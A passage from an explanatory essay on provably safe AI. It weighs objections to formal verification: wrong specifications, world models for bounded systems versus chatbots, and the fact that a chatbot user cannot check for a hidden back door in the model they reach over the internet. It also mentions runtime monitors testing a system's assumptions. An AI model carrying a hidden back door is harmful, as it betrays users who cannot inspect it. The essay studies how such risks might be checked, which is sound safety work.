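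Dickson also doubts that AI will help in time, because even if it gets good at writing proofs, building the models and specifications is harder. The vericoding results fit this view fairly well, since the success rate for proofs rose quickly but a good share of the specifications were wrong. Ammann expects that as proofs become cheaper, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, and part of the ARIA programme is developing ways for people to check them.

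Dickson's last objection is that a buyer can't easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them, which might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. An inspector can open a car and compare the network file with its fingerprint. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it, so they have to trust the company that runs it or an auditor with access. Ammann lists this as an open problem.

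### Effects outside the model

Bridges are Omohundro's main example of physical systems that people can trust. Engineers have precise rules for designing them, and very few collapse. An AI could design a bridge and prove that the design follows the rules. Another commenter replies that the rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro agrees that today's rules wouldn't stop a powerful adversary and wants proofs that cover every attack in a defined class. But somebody has to define that class, and attacks outside it remain possible.

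Even in software, where there is no uncertain physics, it is much easier to prove what a program does than to prove that nothing it does will cause harm elsewhere. The same discussion gives an example. A programmer can prove that a program never misuses its own memory, but a particular sequence of ordinary requests that the program sends over the internet might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule this out, the proof would need the exact code of every system the program might contact.

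A bounded machine avoids most of this problem because it affects the world in only a few ways. A car's designer can list them and limit each one. The car's surroundings also include people, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model should include a set of possible behaviours for them, with a proof that covers the whole set. For example, the model could include pedestrians walking in any direction at up to 3 m/s. The car would have to leave enough room for every case, but it could still drive.

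This method doesn't work nearly as well for a chatbot. As Dickson points out, a reader might post its answer online, quote it in a political speech or email it to a stranger. If the world model includes every possible use, almost any answer could contribute to some harm, so Safe(s) is practically empty and premise 3 fails. If the model leaves out the harmful uses, the chatbot can answer questions, but the proof then assumes that nobody will misuse the answers, even though misuse was the concern.

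Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if this is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This doesn't quite follow, because a plan to cause harm needs only one route that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every way harm could happen. The AI's knowledge of the world might also be stored in its weights in a form nobody could check.

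They make a stronger argument when they say that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators and outside experts can then dispute a particular assumption, and a monitor can test some of the assumptions while the system runs. An explicit model is therefore worth having for open-ended systems as well, even when it is too rough to prove them safe.
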